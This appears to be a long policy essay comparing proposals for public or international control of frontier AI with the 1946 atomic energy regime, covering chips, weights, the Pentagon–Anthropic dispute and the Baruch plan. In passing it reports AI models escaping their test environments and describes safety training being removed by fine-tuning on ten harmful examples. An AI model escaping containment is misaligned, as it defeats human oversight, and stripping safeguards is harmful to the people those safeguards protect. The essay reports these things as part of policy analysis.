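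Finished chips are harder to track. Nvidia sells millions of them a year, and one fits in a suitcase. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who made a detailed case for governing AI through compute, concede that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Smuggling is already common, but it is poorly measured. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China the year before.

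The bigger difficulty is that chips have so many ordinary uses. Almost nobody outside the government needed plutonium in 1946, so the Commission could refuse nearly everyone. But hospitals, banks, film studios and weather services all use advanced chips. A law would therefore have to single out large concentrations of chips, or the training runs that need them. President Biden's 2023 order on AI singled out training runs, requiring developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

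Large data centres are easier to detect. Each draws hundreds of megawatts, about as much as wartime Oak Ridge, and needs a grid connection and cooling equipment that show up in satellite pictures. But an inspector cannot tell from the building whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Hickey, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, concludes from a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles that verification works better when permitted and forbidden systems look different. Baker, in the same review, is more hopeful. He thinks inspectors could reduce the difficulty to levels they have managed with nuclear weapons, provided they concentrate on hardware and governments develop the methods in advance.

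### Weights

A monopolist would most want the weights, which are the finished product, as plutonium was. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive.

The owner of a plutonium store can take stock and find a kilogram missing, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so its owner may never learn of the theft. An authority could count only the copies it had approved. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) made much the same point, that people notice when nuclear assets move, while nobody can contain a model once its developer has released it openly.

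A state can withhold a model's weights until they are released or leaked, because they sit in a limited number of guarded data centres. In January 2025 the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of the most capable models, except those whose developers had published the weights. The Trump administration withdrew these controls that May.

Even if the file is guarded, a competitor can collect the model's answers and train its own model to imitate them, a method called distillation. Developers are exposed to this because they earn their money by letting people use the model. Gibbons compares this with nuclear "surety", the Pentagon's term for keeping weapons safe, secure and under positive control. The armed forces achieve surety by letting almost nobody near the weapons, while AI companies depend on reaching as many users as possible. A state monopoly could restrict access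 far more tightly, but it would lose most of the civilian benefit.

### Methods and people

Much of what people know about training AI models is in published papers rather than inside guarded plants, and the rest moves with researchers when they change jobs. The 2017 Google paper "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. All eight of its authors later left the company, though one came back.

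Even the atomic record gives little reason to expect that a state could keep AI ideas secret. Hatz's review summarises a study by Grace of Leo Szilard, the physicist who tried to persuade colleagues to keep fission research secret before the war. Grace finds he had limited or ambiguous success at best. The review also covers Ord's analysis of Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, which concludes that key ideas in AI would leak at a similar rate even with security as strict as at Los Alamos, leaving rivals close behind. Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy can damage an organisation's own deliberation and the trust it needs to cooperate with others.

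Secrecy would still slow a rival down, because building a working training system takes thousands of small decisions beyond the idea described in a paper. But it would give the state a lead of some months, which is much weaker than exclusive possession.

Under the 1946 Act, the government screened people but did not conscript them. A government could count the researchers who know how to train a frontier model and refuse them clearances, but it could not make them work. Many would also fail the usual citizenship requirement. MacroPolo, a research group that tracked the origins of leading AI researchers in 2022, found that slightly more of those at American institutions had started their careers in China than in the United States. The Manhattan Project also relied on foreigners, one of whom, Klaus Fuchs, was a Soviet spy.

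| Input | Can an authority count it? | Can it withhold it? | Can it keep it secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Yes, by weight | Yes | Production methods and quantities, for some years |
| Chip-making machines | Yes | Only with Dutch and Taiwanese help | Too many people already know the design principles |
| Chips | In large clusters; single chips poorly | From large buyers, less so from smugglers | No |
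| Data centres | Yes | Yes, at home | No |
| Weights | Only the approved copies | Until a release or leak | Until a release or leak |
| Training methods | No | Hardly | For months, perhaps |
| Skilled people | Yes | It can bar them but not compel them | What they know leaves with them |

### What it would cost

In 1946, Congress moved property from one part of the government to another. The Manhattan Project had cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plan to invest $725 billion in 2026 alone, about twenty times as much.

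Much of the $725 billion will pay for data centres abroad or for ordinary cloud services, and a state that wanted only frontier training would need a fraction of it. The American economy is also far larger now, but the four companies' plans for one year still come to more than 2% of a year's national output, compared with a little under 1% for the whole wartime project.

Buying the companies would be harder still. In October 2025 investors valued Nvidia alone at $5 trillion, roughly what the federal government collects in a year. A government could leave the chip designers private and buy only the model developers, but it would depend on suppliers it didn't own. It would also have to keep paying them, because a frontier model becomes outdated much faster than an enrichment plant.

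### The legal routes

Congress could pass a new statute, as it did in 1946. Its power over interstate commerce and national defence is probably broad enough to let a federal agency own new frontier models, but the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" for private property it takes, which courts usually read as the market price. A law that left the companies in private hands and required a licence to train large models would cost far less, since regulation that reduces a property's value does not always count as taking it. A ban on publishing weights would also raise a First Amendment question. Federal appeals judges around 2000 treated the source code of encryption programs as a form of speech, but courts have not settled whether a file of numbers that no human can read is speech too.

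Without a new statute, the president would probably turn to the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' and allocate scarce materials, so a president could use it to claim chips or computing time. In 2020 President Trump used it to order General Motors to make ventilators, and the Biden administration based its reporting rule on the Act's power to collect industrial information. The Act would not give the government ownership, because Congress let its original power to requisition property lapse in 1953. The regulations also allow a company to turn down an order for something it does not normally supply, so a developer asked for a version of its model without safety restrictions could argue that it does not sell one.

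Purchase by agreement avoids most of these disputes if Congress provides the money. In August 2025 the government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly in grants it had already promised. But it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so Intel's managers still run the company.

In 1952 the Supreme Court closed off a more direct route, seizure by presidential order. With a steel strike hours away during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The existing managers kept running them, nominally for the government. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Court ruled six to three that Truman had no authority to seize the mills. No statute permitted it, and Congress had considered giving presidents such a power in 1947 and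 decided against it. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, and later courts have followed his opinion more than the majority's.

*Youngstown* does not forbid nationalisation. Woodrow Wilson's takeover of the telephones in 1918 was lawful because Congress had authorised it that July. But a president who seized an AI company in an emergency without authorisation from Congress would be relying on the kind of power that Truman claimed and the Supreme Court rejected.

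### What the Pentagon could do to Anthropic

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested the government's leverage over a frontier developer in 2026. In summer 2025 the Pentagon had given contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It was already using Anthropic's model, Claude, under a policy written for government customers. In September 2025 it insisted on using Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

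The dispute became public in February 2026. Pentagon officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act to get the model on their terms, but then excluded it instead. On March 4 the department notified Anthropic under two procurement laws that it was labelling the company a supply chain risk. The label stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, as CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports.

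Because the Pentagon had used two laws, Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation, finding that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Gibbons writes that the courts have found the designation unlawful, but only the California court did.

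The appeals court's reasons matter for the question of ownership. The judges noted that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The department therefore had grounds to fear that the company might alter Claude to block military work. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, whatever its motive (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach any contractor.

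On November 18, the government opposed the request for rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant it, because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

Whoever wins, the Pentagon did not get what it first wanted, which was Claude without the two restrictions. It could hurt Anthropic commercially and take its business elsewhere, but it could not direct how the company built the model. Union Carbide never had that independence when it ran Paducah for the Commission. The episode is some evidence that a government that only buys AI has less control than one that owns the weights, although a department with three other suppliers had little need to push further. The threat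 of exclusion did not make Anthropic give in, but a company with less money might have.

### Does atomic secrecy law already cover AI?

The restricted data doctrine, one part of the atomic regime, may apply to AI without new legislation. It covers information on nuclear weapons whoever produces it, so it might cover a model's output. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that a model which gave instructions for a nuclear bomb could well be communicating restricted data, even if it had pieced them together from public sources. The government made the same argument about Howard Morland's article in *The Progressive*. Officials could subpoena the developer to examine the model, and the Attorney General could ask a court to block its release.

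Zhang and Henderson distinguish between closed models and those with published weights. If a closed model contains nuclear secrets but its filters keep them from users, perhaps only the outputs count as secret. No filter is reliable once the weights are published, so the weights might be restricted data from the moment training put the information into them. In that case, the developer would have published a secret and could not withdraw it.

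The law also requires intent to injure the United States or reason to believe that the information will be used to injure it. The judge in the *Progressive* case more or less assumed that there was reason to believe this once he found the information dangerous. Developers who have publicly warned that their models might help build weapons would have trouble claiming that they had not considered this risk.

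Zhang and Henderson put the chance of liability high, which seems more than the case can support, because it rests on a preliminary order that no appeals court reviewed. Much of what counts as restricted data is classified, so a developer without cleared staff can't know exactly what to filter out. Large developers can ask officials privately, but Zhang and Henderson point out that smaller ones need a formal procedure. Zhang and Henderson also want the government to publish thresholds, and they wonder whether controlling information is still the right approach. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who described himself as a below-average physics student, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources.

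The doctrine covers only nuclear information. It gives the government no control over a model that can break into computer networks or help someone make a pathogen, and developers worry more about those dangers.

### Seven proposals and the control each would give

Proposals for public control range from taking over the companies to taking a small share of their profits. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* calls for a takeover. Seizure would give the government the weights, the staff contracts and the power to decide on every release. Under *Youngstown* it would require an act of Congress, and under the Fifth Amendment the government would have to pay compensation, so legally it would be a compulsory purchase.

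Jennings proposes an AI commission modelled on the Atomic Energy Commission. Its control over AI would depend on which of the 1946 powers Congress copied. It would be a monopolist if it owned all frontier weights, but if it only licensed training runs, it would be more like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors without owning them.

Daniel Poneman, a former deputy secretary of energy, would have the Energy Department work through contractors, as it has long done. Contractors run 16 of its 17 national laboratories. The department has also begun to host frontier models at its own sites. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Under full contractor operation, the government would pay for the training and own the result, while the developer's engineers did the work for a fee. Union Carbide could accept such terms because it had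 a large chemical business elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic have no other business, and their investors did not invest to earn a fixed fee.

*The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), by Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal, proposes that the government build and run its own models with its own employees, alongside private companies. This would take nobody's property, so it avoids the constitutional problems. The state would gain engineers who understand the technology and a model that no supplier could withdraw. But it would not control anyone else's models, and it would start with less computing power than private developers have. El Capitan, the government supercomputer that became the world's fastest in 2024, has about 44,000 processors suited to AI, while xAI had assembled around 200,000 chips in Memphis by the middle of 2025.

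In 2024, Cheng and Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a research group, described "soft nationalisation". They expected the government to gain control in steps, through security rules, clearances, testing and contracts, and to stop well short of owning the companies. Each step needs less political support than a takeover. Together they could still give the government substantial control, because a company whose staff need clearances and whose releases need approval has lost much of its independence. The Anthropic dispute suggests that the process might be contentious and that courts will intervene in parts of it.

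The other two proposals concern shares. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would give the public a 50 percent voting stake. Other shareholders could not outvote the public, but to win a vote it would need some of them to support it or not vote. It would also have to act through the board, which normally has a duty to the owners as a whole and might hesitate to give up profits for public safety. Existing investors would probably sue for compensation if the public got the shares for free. OpenAI has suggested a 5 percent stake, which would give the public a share of any profits but is far too small to overrule the other shareholders.

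| Proposal | Who would own the weights | What the government could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure (Ackerman) | Government | Everything, including release |
| AI commission (Jennings) | Depends on the statute | At least who may train, if it has licensing power |
| Contractor operation (Poneman) | Government, if it pays for the training | Targets, security and release |
| Public developer (Sitaraman and Pascal) | Government, for its own models only | Its own models |
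| Soft nationalisation (Cheng and Katzke) | Companies | Security, testing and perhaps release |
| 50 percent stake (Sanders) | Companies | A block on shareholder votes, and influence over the board |
| 5 percent stake (OpenAI) | Companies | Almost nothing |

### Objections to public control

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, has argued for years that central control of AI would require intrusive surveillance of computing and that rival countries would not cooperate. How intrusive the surveillance would be depends on how large a computing cluster must be before the authority monitors it. An authority that watched only the largest clusters could leave almost every computer user alone. But as training methods improve, the same capability needs fewer chips, so the authority would have to watch more people or stop controlling models that it once considered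 dangerous.

The point about rivals is stronger, because the 1946 Act delayed neither the Soviet Union nor Britain by much. Supporters of public control can answer that a domestic monopoly would still reduce domestic accidents such as the Hugging Face break-in. That reply is fair, but supporters who make it give up the claim that a monopoly protects against foreign governments.

The Commission built bombs quickly and was slow only with civilian power, which mattered less to Washington. Its record therefore doesn't support, as a general rule, opponents' further claim that the state would be slow. A state AI monopoly might likewise do well at military and intelligence work while hospitals and small companies waited, with no other supplier to turn to. That would be a real drawback for a technology with so many civilian uses.

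A state monopolist would also need someone to check it. The Commission's treatment of Oppenheimer and the Rongelap islanders is a reason to distrust an agency that judges its own work in secret, and a single government project would likewise concentrate a good deal of power. Gibbons counters that a president has a democratic mandate and can be impeached, and officers can refuse an illegal order, while the head of an AI company answers mainly to investors. She favours oversight and regulation that apply to every company, which would not require the government to own any of them.

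### Which differences from nuclear weapons matter

Many critics reject the nuclear comparison altogether. *The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, a 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs* that Minval Politika published in Russian, lists several differences. Officials can track nuclear materials far better than the components of AI. States built nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, while private companies with commercial motives build AI. Nuclear technology also has relatively few uses compared with AI, which can be used almost everywhere.

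According to the essay, AI has also had no equivalent of Hiroshima. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have escaped their test environments, which alarmed Washington, but the incidents did no large-scale damage and are remote from most people's lives. Such events, in the essay's view, are unlikely to sustain the political pressure that lasting oversight needs.

On one sceptical account of the nuclear record, high costs explain some of the restraint that people credit to controls. Sweden and Switzerland gave up their weapons programmes partly because of the expense, while South Korea and Taiwan gave up theirs under American pressure. Countries that were determined enough, such as India and Pakistan, built the bomb anyway. This should worry anyone who relies on the high cost of frontier AI to limit its spread, because cheaper models soon catch up with expensive ones.

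Hatz defends the comparison, but on narrower grounds than those who use it in popular debate. She sorted the 43 works in her review into early development, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation, with no group for public ownership. She left out works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case closely, so the review probably underrepresents people who dismiss it outright. Writers on domestic regulation are the most optimistic, and they borrow from nuclear safety rules, inspection and liability, all of which are compatible with private ownership. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, likewise argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks.

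Some of these differences matter more than others for a state monopoly. Private ownership makes a takeover expensive and slow, but Congress can still buy the assets. Without an event like Hiroshima, Congress is unlikely to pass the necessary law for now, though one disaster could change that. Because chips give off no radiation, the state would have to track them through registers and inspections, which cost money and would miss some of them.

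A state could not buy back model weights that developers have already published, and no secrecy law would erase what researchers in other countries know about training models. AI also has so many ordinary uses that a monopoly over all of it would require the government to run much of the economy's software. And as long as the best chips come mainly from Taiwan, the United States could not shut other countries out alone.

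The US government could still monopolise the training of new frontier models inside the United States, holding the weights and deciding who may use them. The monopoly would end if such training no longer needed data centres too large to hide, if someone copied the weights, or if another country trained an equally good model.

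## The Acheson–Lilienthal plan for international ownership

A monopoly inside the United States could not stop other countries from building bombs. The State Department worked on that problem while Congress argued over the domestic law. In January 1946 the United Nations created its own Atomic Energy Commission. Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare an American position, and the committee passed the work to five consultants.

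David Lilienthal, then head of the TVA, chaired the group. Charles Thomas was a vice president of the chemical company Monsanto, Harry Winne was a vice president of General Electric, and Chester Barnard was president of New Jersey Bell. Oppenheimer was the only physicist. The group at first expected to list options without recommending any. They visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, worked almost full time for more than seven weeks and signed a unanimous report on March 16.

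Two of the five consultants had worked on opposite sides of the telephone business. Barnard ran one of the Bell System's local companies. Lilienthal had represented Chicago in a dispute over Illinois Bell's rates that reached the Supreme Court in 1930 and eventually brought customers about $20 million in refunds. Later, as a utility regulator in Wisconsin, he tried to cut another Bell company's rates by 12.5%, but the courts stopped him. The consultants wrote that milder cases had already shown how hard it is for one organisation to inspect another in detail. They named no cases, but Barnard and Lilienthal may well have been thinking of utilities.

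### Why inspectors would not be enough

After Hiroshima, many people wanted a treaty that outlawed atomic bombs, with inspectors to catch violations. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) started from that idea but rejected it, because a country needs the same ore and much the same plants for atomic power as for bombs. Under such a treaty, a country could lawfully build most of what a bomb programme requires, and other countries would have to trust it not to take the last steps.

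Inspectors would therefore have to establish what a lawful plant was really for. The consultants cited an estimate that one enrichment plant of the main Oak Ridge type would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as meters, question staff of any rank and keep track of where scientists worked. The consultants thought Americans would resent this as much as anyone.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report also doubted that able scientists would take a job that consisted of auditing other people and looking for bad faith. An agency that did no research of its own would fall behind the engineers it was watching and might not recognise a new kind of plant.

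The consultants worried most about rivalry. If every country could run dangerous plants, each would suspect the others of preparing to cheat, which would give it a reason to start a secret programme first. More inspectors would not remove that motive. The consultants still wanted inspection, but they wanted to make the job small enough for inspectors to manage.

### What the Authority would own

The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed transferring all dangerous atomic work from nations to an international body, the Atomic Development Authority. The authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors, and only it could do research on atomic explosives.

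The consultants thought this feasible because no natural material can sustain a chain reaction without uranium. Uranium also had few commercial uses in 1946, and geologists believed that rich deposits were rare. The geologists were wrong, and the Soviet Union soon got large amounts of ore from East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

International ownership would change what inspectors had to look for. If governments could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who found a mine would still have to find out where the ore was going, but if only the Authority could mine it, any mine run by a government would be a violation. The consultants called this a "red light", and they applied the same reasoning to reactors and enrichment plants. They thought a country might hide one of these operations, but not the whole chain from mine to bomb.

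The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed that the international Authority develop atomic power as well as police it, partly so that it could recruit good people. Its engineers would visit licensed reactors to give technical advice, and would learn more there than a policeman could. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might present its evidence to an international court, which could ask the country to grant access.

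The Authority could not have defended its plants against a host country. The consultants therefore proposed to spread plants and stockpiles among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, other countries would still have similar ones. A seizure would at least warn the other countries. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, estimated that a government could make a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

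### Dangerous and safe activities

The consultants called an activity dangerous if it solved any one of the three main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough fissile material of the right quality, and turning that material into a weapon. Mining was dangerous by this test even though a miner with no enrichment plant could not make a bomb. The consultants did not class activities as dangerous if they involved only small quantities of material.

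| Activity | Who would run it |
|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium, and to a lesser extent thorium | The Authority |
| Enriching uranium | The Authority |
| Making and extracting plutonium | The Authority |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority |
| Power reactors using denatured fuel | Nations or companies, with a licence and some supervision |
| Small research reactors using denatured fuel | Nations or companies, with a licence and light inspection |
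| Radioactive tracers for medicine and research | Nations or companies, with no safety limits |

Each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous reactor that made its fuel. The Authority would therefore have produced about half of the world's atomic power, and nations and companies could have competed to produce the rest. In principle, the plan gave private business a larger role than Congress allowed it that August.

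The two kinds of licensed reactor depended on "denaturing". The Authority would mix the fissile material with another isotope of the same element, so that it still worked as reactor fuel but was hard to use in a bomb. To undo the mixing, a country would need a smaller version of the separation plants at Oak Ridge. The consultants thought a country would need two or three years to turn the fuel of one power reactor into a few bombs.

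The public thought denaturing was a stronger safeguard than it was. Within two weeks of the report's publication, Groves assembled 12 project scientists to correct this impression. In their statement, which appears in the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), they conceded that some denatured material would still explode, though with much less force. A country would need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material for several bombs, but only months if it already had the plant. Oppenheimer and Thomas were among the signers.

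*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies these negotiations for lessons about AI, says that denaturing is not technically possible. That is too sweeping for uranium, because ordinary reactor fuel contains only about 3–5% uranium-235 and cannot explode like a bomb, although a country with an enrichment plant can enrich it further. The claim is largely right for plutonium, since in 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made from what it later described as reactor-grade plutonium.

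If denaturing did not work, plutonium-fuelled power stations would have belonged on the list of dangerous activities, and the plan would have left less of the industry to private companies. The case for international ownership of the mines and enrichment plants would have been just as strong.

### The order of the handover

The consultants left the timing of the handover mostly to negotiators. They insisted only that the Authority begin by surveying and taking control of raw materials. Production plants would come later, and explosives last. The United States would release its secrets in stages too, starting with enough theory for other governments to judge the plan. Acheson's committee estimated that this first release might save a well-equipped country as much as a year in a five-year bomb programme.

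The plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the start. The consultants assured American readers that if the plan collapsed halfway, the country would still have its plants and would be well placed to rearm. Soviet officials had good reason to dislike this arrangement.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, largely because conservatives in Congress would accept him. Baruch refused to be what he called a "messenger boy" for the consultants and rewrote parts of their plan. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reprints his June 14 speech.

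Bernard Baruch kept the Authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council could veto any penalty, so he asked them to give up the veto in atomic matters, arguing that a bomb left no time for debate. Critics, including Acheson, replied that the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Council decided.

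Zaidi and Dafoe count an early survey of Soviet uranium among Baruch's changes, although the consultants had also put raw materials first. Baruch was firmer than the consultants about when the United States would stop making bombs, which would happen only once the whole system of control, including penalties, was working. He was vaguer about mines, which the Authority would control in ways that depended on the deposit.

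Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a rival plan five days later. It would have banned the production and use of atomic weapons and required countries to destroy existing stocks within three months. Only the United States would have had to disarm, because no other country had atomic bombs. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report from that June, adds that governments would have had six months to pass laws against violations.

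| | Consultants | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority runs them and owns their output | Nations keep them |
| Checks | Ownership, licences and some inspection | Ownership, licences and inspection, with guaranteed access | A committee under the Security Council |
| Punishment | Other nations respond to the warning | Fixed penalties, with no veto | National laws and the Security Council, with the veto |
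| American bombs | Given up on a date to be negotiated | Given up once controls work | Destroyed within three months |

At the end of July, Gromyko told a UN committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. One of his scientific advisers, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned Moscow in October that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether. Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov then proposed permanent international inspection under the Security Council, where the veto would still have applied, and Stalin approved the idea in November.

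The Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals on December 30, 1946, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (*1946*, 1946), covering the vote for the New York Herald Tribune, expected Gromyko to oppose the plan in the Security Council, where he had a veto. The plan was dead by early 1947, though talks continued into 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, surprising most American intelligence and military planners.

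### Why the plan failed

Baruch had told the American public so often that the veto question was vital that he could hardly compromise on it. But a more tactful envoy would still have had to ask for wide access for foreigners, which Soviet leaders thought would endanger the state. Even the consultants' milder version of the plan would have sent foreign geologists across the Soviet Union and put foreign managers in charge of plants there.

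Soviet aims may have been fixed before the talks began. The historian David Holloway points out in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that Stalin started a crash bomb programme in August 1945, seven months before the consultants finished. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. The early start is better evidence than Gromyko's recollection, but it isn't conclusive, since a government can build a weapon and still be willing to trade it away.

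The Americans weren't eager to give up their lead either. The United States was demobilising its army and relied on the bomb to deter a Soviet attack on Western Europe. Groves told readers of a popular magazine in 1948 that Soviet industry was far from able to copy the Manhattan Project. Officials who believed this saw little reason to trade away the monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini that July, while the UN was discussing the American plan.

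The two sides also disagreed about who should go first. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace complained that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards, the state of its research and the size of its uranium deposits, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue. Gromyko's plan had the opposite fault, because the Americans would have had to destroy their bombs before anyone knew what the Soviet Union was building. An earlier State Department plan, from December 1945, allowed a new stage to begin before the previous one was complete. Truman was angry that Byrnes took a version to Moscow that left out the passages on stages.

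Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough causes for the plan to fail, and they warn against reading too much into the outcome of a single case. The deepest difficulty seems to have been deciding who would go first, because that would have troubled even two governments that wanted a deal. Stalin and Truman did not want one badly enough to look for a solution.

### What came instead

The world ended up with the arrangement the consultants had rejected, national ownership with international inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China kept their bombs, and the other members promised not to build any. Those other members may own reactors and even enrichment plants if they let the agency's inspectors account for the nuclear material.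 The agency assumes that a first bomb might take about 8 kilograms of plutonium.

The consultants were right about some of the weaknesses. IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites in the 1980s but missed a large secret programme, which came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The agency then sought wider powers to look for undeclared work. North Korea joined the treaty, left it in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

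Still, the outcome was much better than they had feared. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and only nine have it now. Inspections helped, but so did American alliances, export controls and spy satellites. Governments have also kept using inspection. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements that required verification, over more than 50 years. But the 1970 treaty had an easier task than the 1946 plan, since it did not require any country to give up bombs it already had.

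A little of the idea of international ownership survived in Urenco, a uranium enrichment company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up together in the early 1970s. Joint ownership did not stop Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer who worked for one of Urenco's Dutch subcontractors, from taking centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them in its bomb programme.

### Lessons for AI

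In 1946 the only country with the bomb officially proposed giving it up, which would have sounded absurd a year earlier. Zaidi and Dafoe draw one encouraging lesson from this, that a frightening technology and a sense of crisis can make radical schemes respectable. But such support may be shallow. People backed the plan for different reasons, some cynical, and the scientists who might have improved it spent much of their energy on the domestic bill.

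They also give reasons to doubt the comparison. One is that AI is privately owned and widely used by civilians. Another is that a country with enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and strike back gains little from more of them, whereas nobody can see where the advantage from better AI would level off. That difference would make a lead in AI harder to give up than the nuclear lead was in 1946.

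Most researchers in Hatz's review treat Baruch's failure as a warning. One group, Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024), explicitly revives the consultants' idea of international control.

### A single international developer

The closest AI counterpart to the Atomic Development Authority is the Multinational AGI Consortium, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) Member states would fund one secure laboratory and ban everyone else from developing the most advanced models.

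The "red light" applies well to AI. If only the consortium may train models above a certain size, inspectors who find another training run above that size don't need to establish its purpose. They would still have to find the run and measure it, which is harder than finding a uranium mine because large data centres are common and lawful. The consultants' reasons for combining research with policing also apply, since a laboratory at the frontier could attract good researchers and its staff would know what to look for.

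Spreading the plants among countries would not work in the same way for AI. A government that seized a plutonium plant in 1946 would have needed months to make a bomb, giving other countries time to respond, whereas one that seized a data centre holding an unencrypted frontier model could start using it almost at once. The consortium could restore the balance by giving every member a copy of the weights, but then every member would have the dangerous model itself.

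Denaturing has a rough counterpart in safety training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests but is often much easier to undo. Qi and colleagues (2023) removed most of the safeguards from one of OpenAI's models by training it further on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered out text useful for making biological weapons, and their models resisted extensive retraining on it. But a model without this knowledge can still use it if someone supplies the documents. As with denatured uranium, the result is probably no more than a delay.

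The consortium would also face the old quarrel over who goes first. The United States would want China to open its data centres before American companies had to hand over their best models, and China would want the reverse.

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group, suggest Intelsat as a less demanding model. Founded in 1964, Intelsat ran communications satellites for its member countries, which had votes in proportion to their investment. The United States began with a share of about 61% and got a working system quickly because it did not need Soviet consent. The Soviet Union later set up a rival. An AI version could share the benefits and perhaps the safety work among allies, but it would not address the rivalry with China, and the consultants considered rivalry the central problem.

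### An inspection agency

An agency like the IAEA is a more popular idea than international ownership. Besides Hassabis and Altman, academics and the UN Secretary-General have embraced the comparison, according to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025). In 2023 three of OpenAI's leaders proposed an authority that would inspect the most capable AI projects, require audits and restrict how companies release models. Under their proposal, companies and nations would keep ownership.

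*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) separates these functions. One body would set safety standards and monitor compliance, while another, a partnership of governments and companies, would develop advanced AI and spread access to it. The consultants would have objected, because they expected a body that only inspected to fall behind technically. An AI agency might reduce this problem by hiring researchers from the companies, as Britain's AI Security Institute has done, but it would still see only the methods the companies chose to show it.

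The Acheson–Lilienthal report's main objection to relying on inspection also applies to AI. A company can use the same chips and largely the same methods to train a model for customer service and one that can attack computer networks, so inspectors would have to examine the model itself. An inspection agency would also do nothing to reduce companies' reasons to race.

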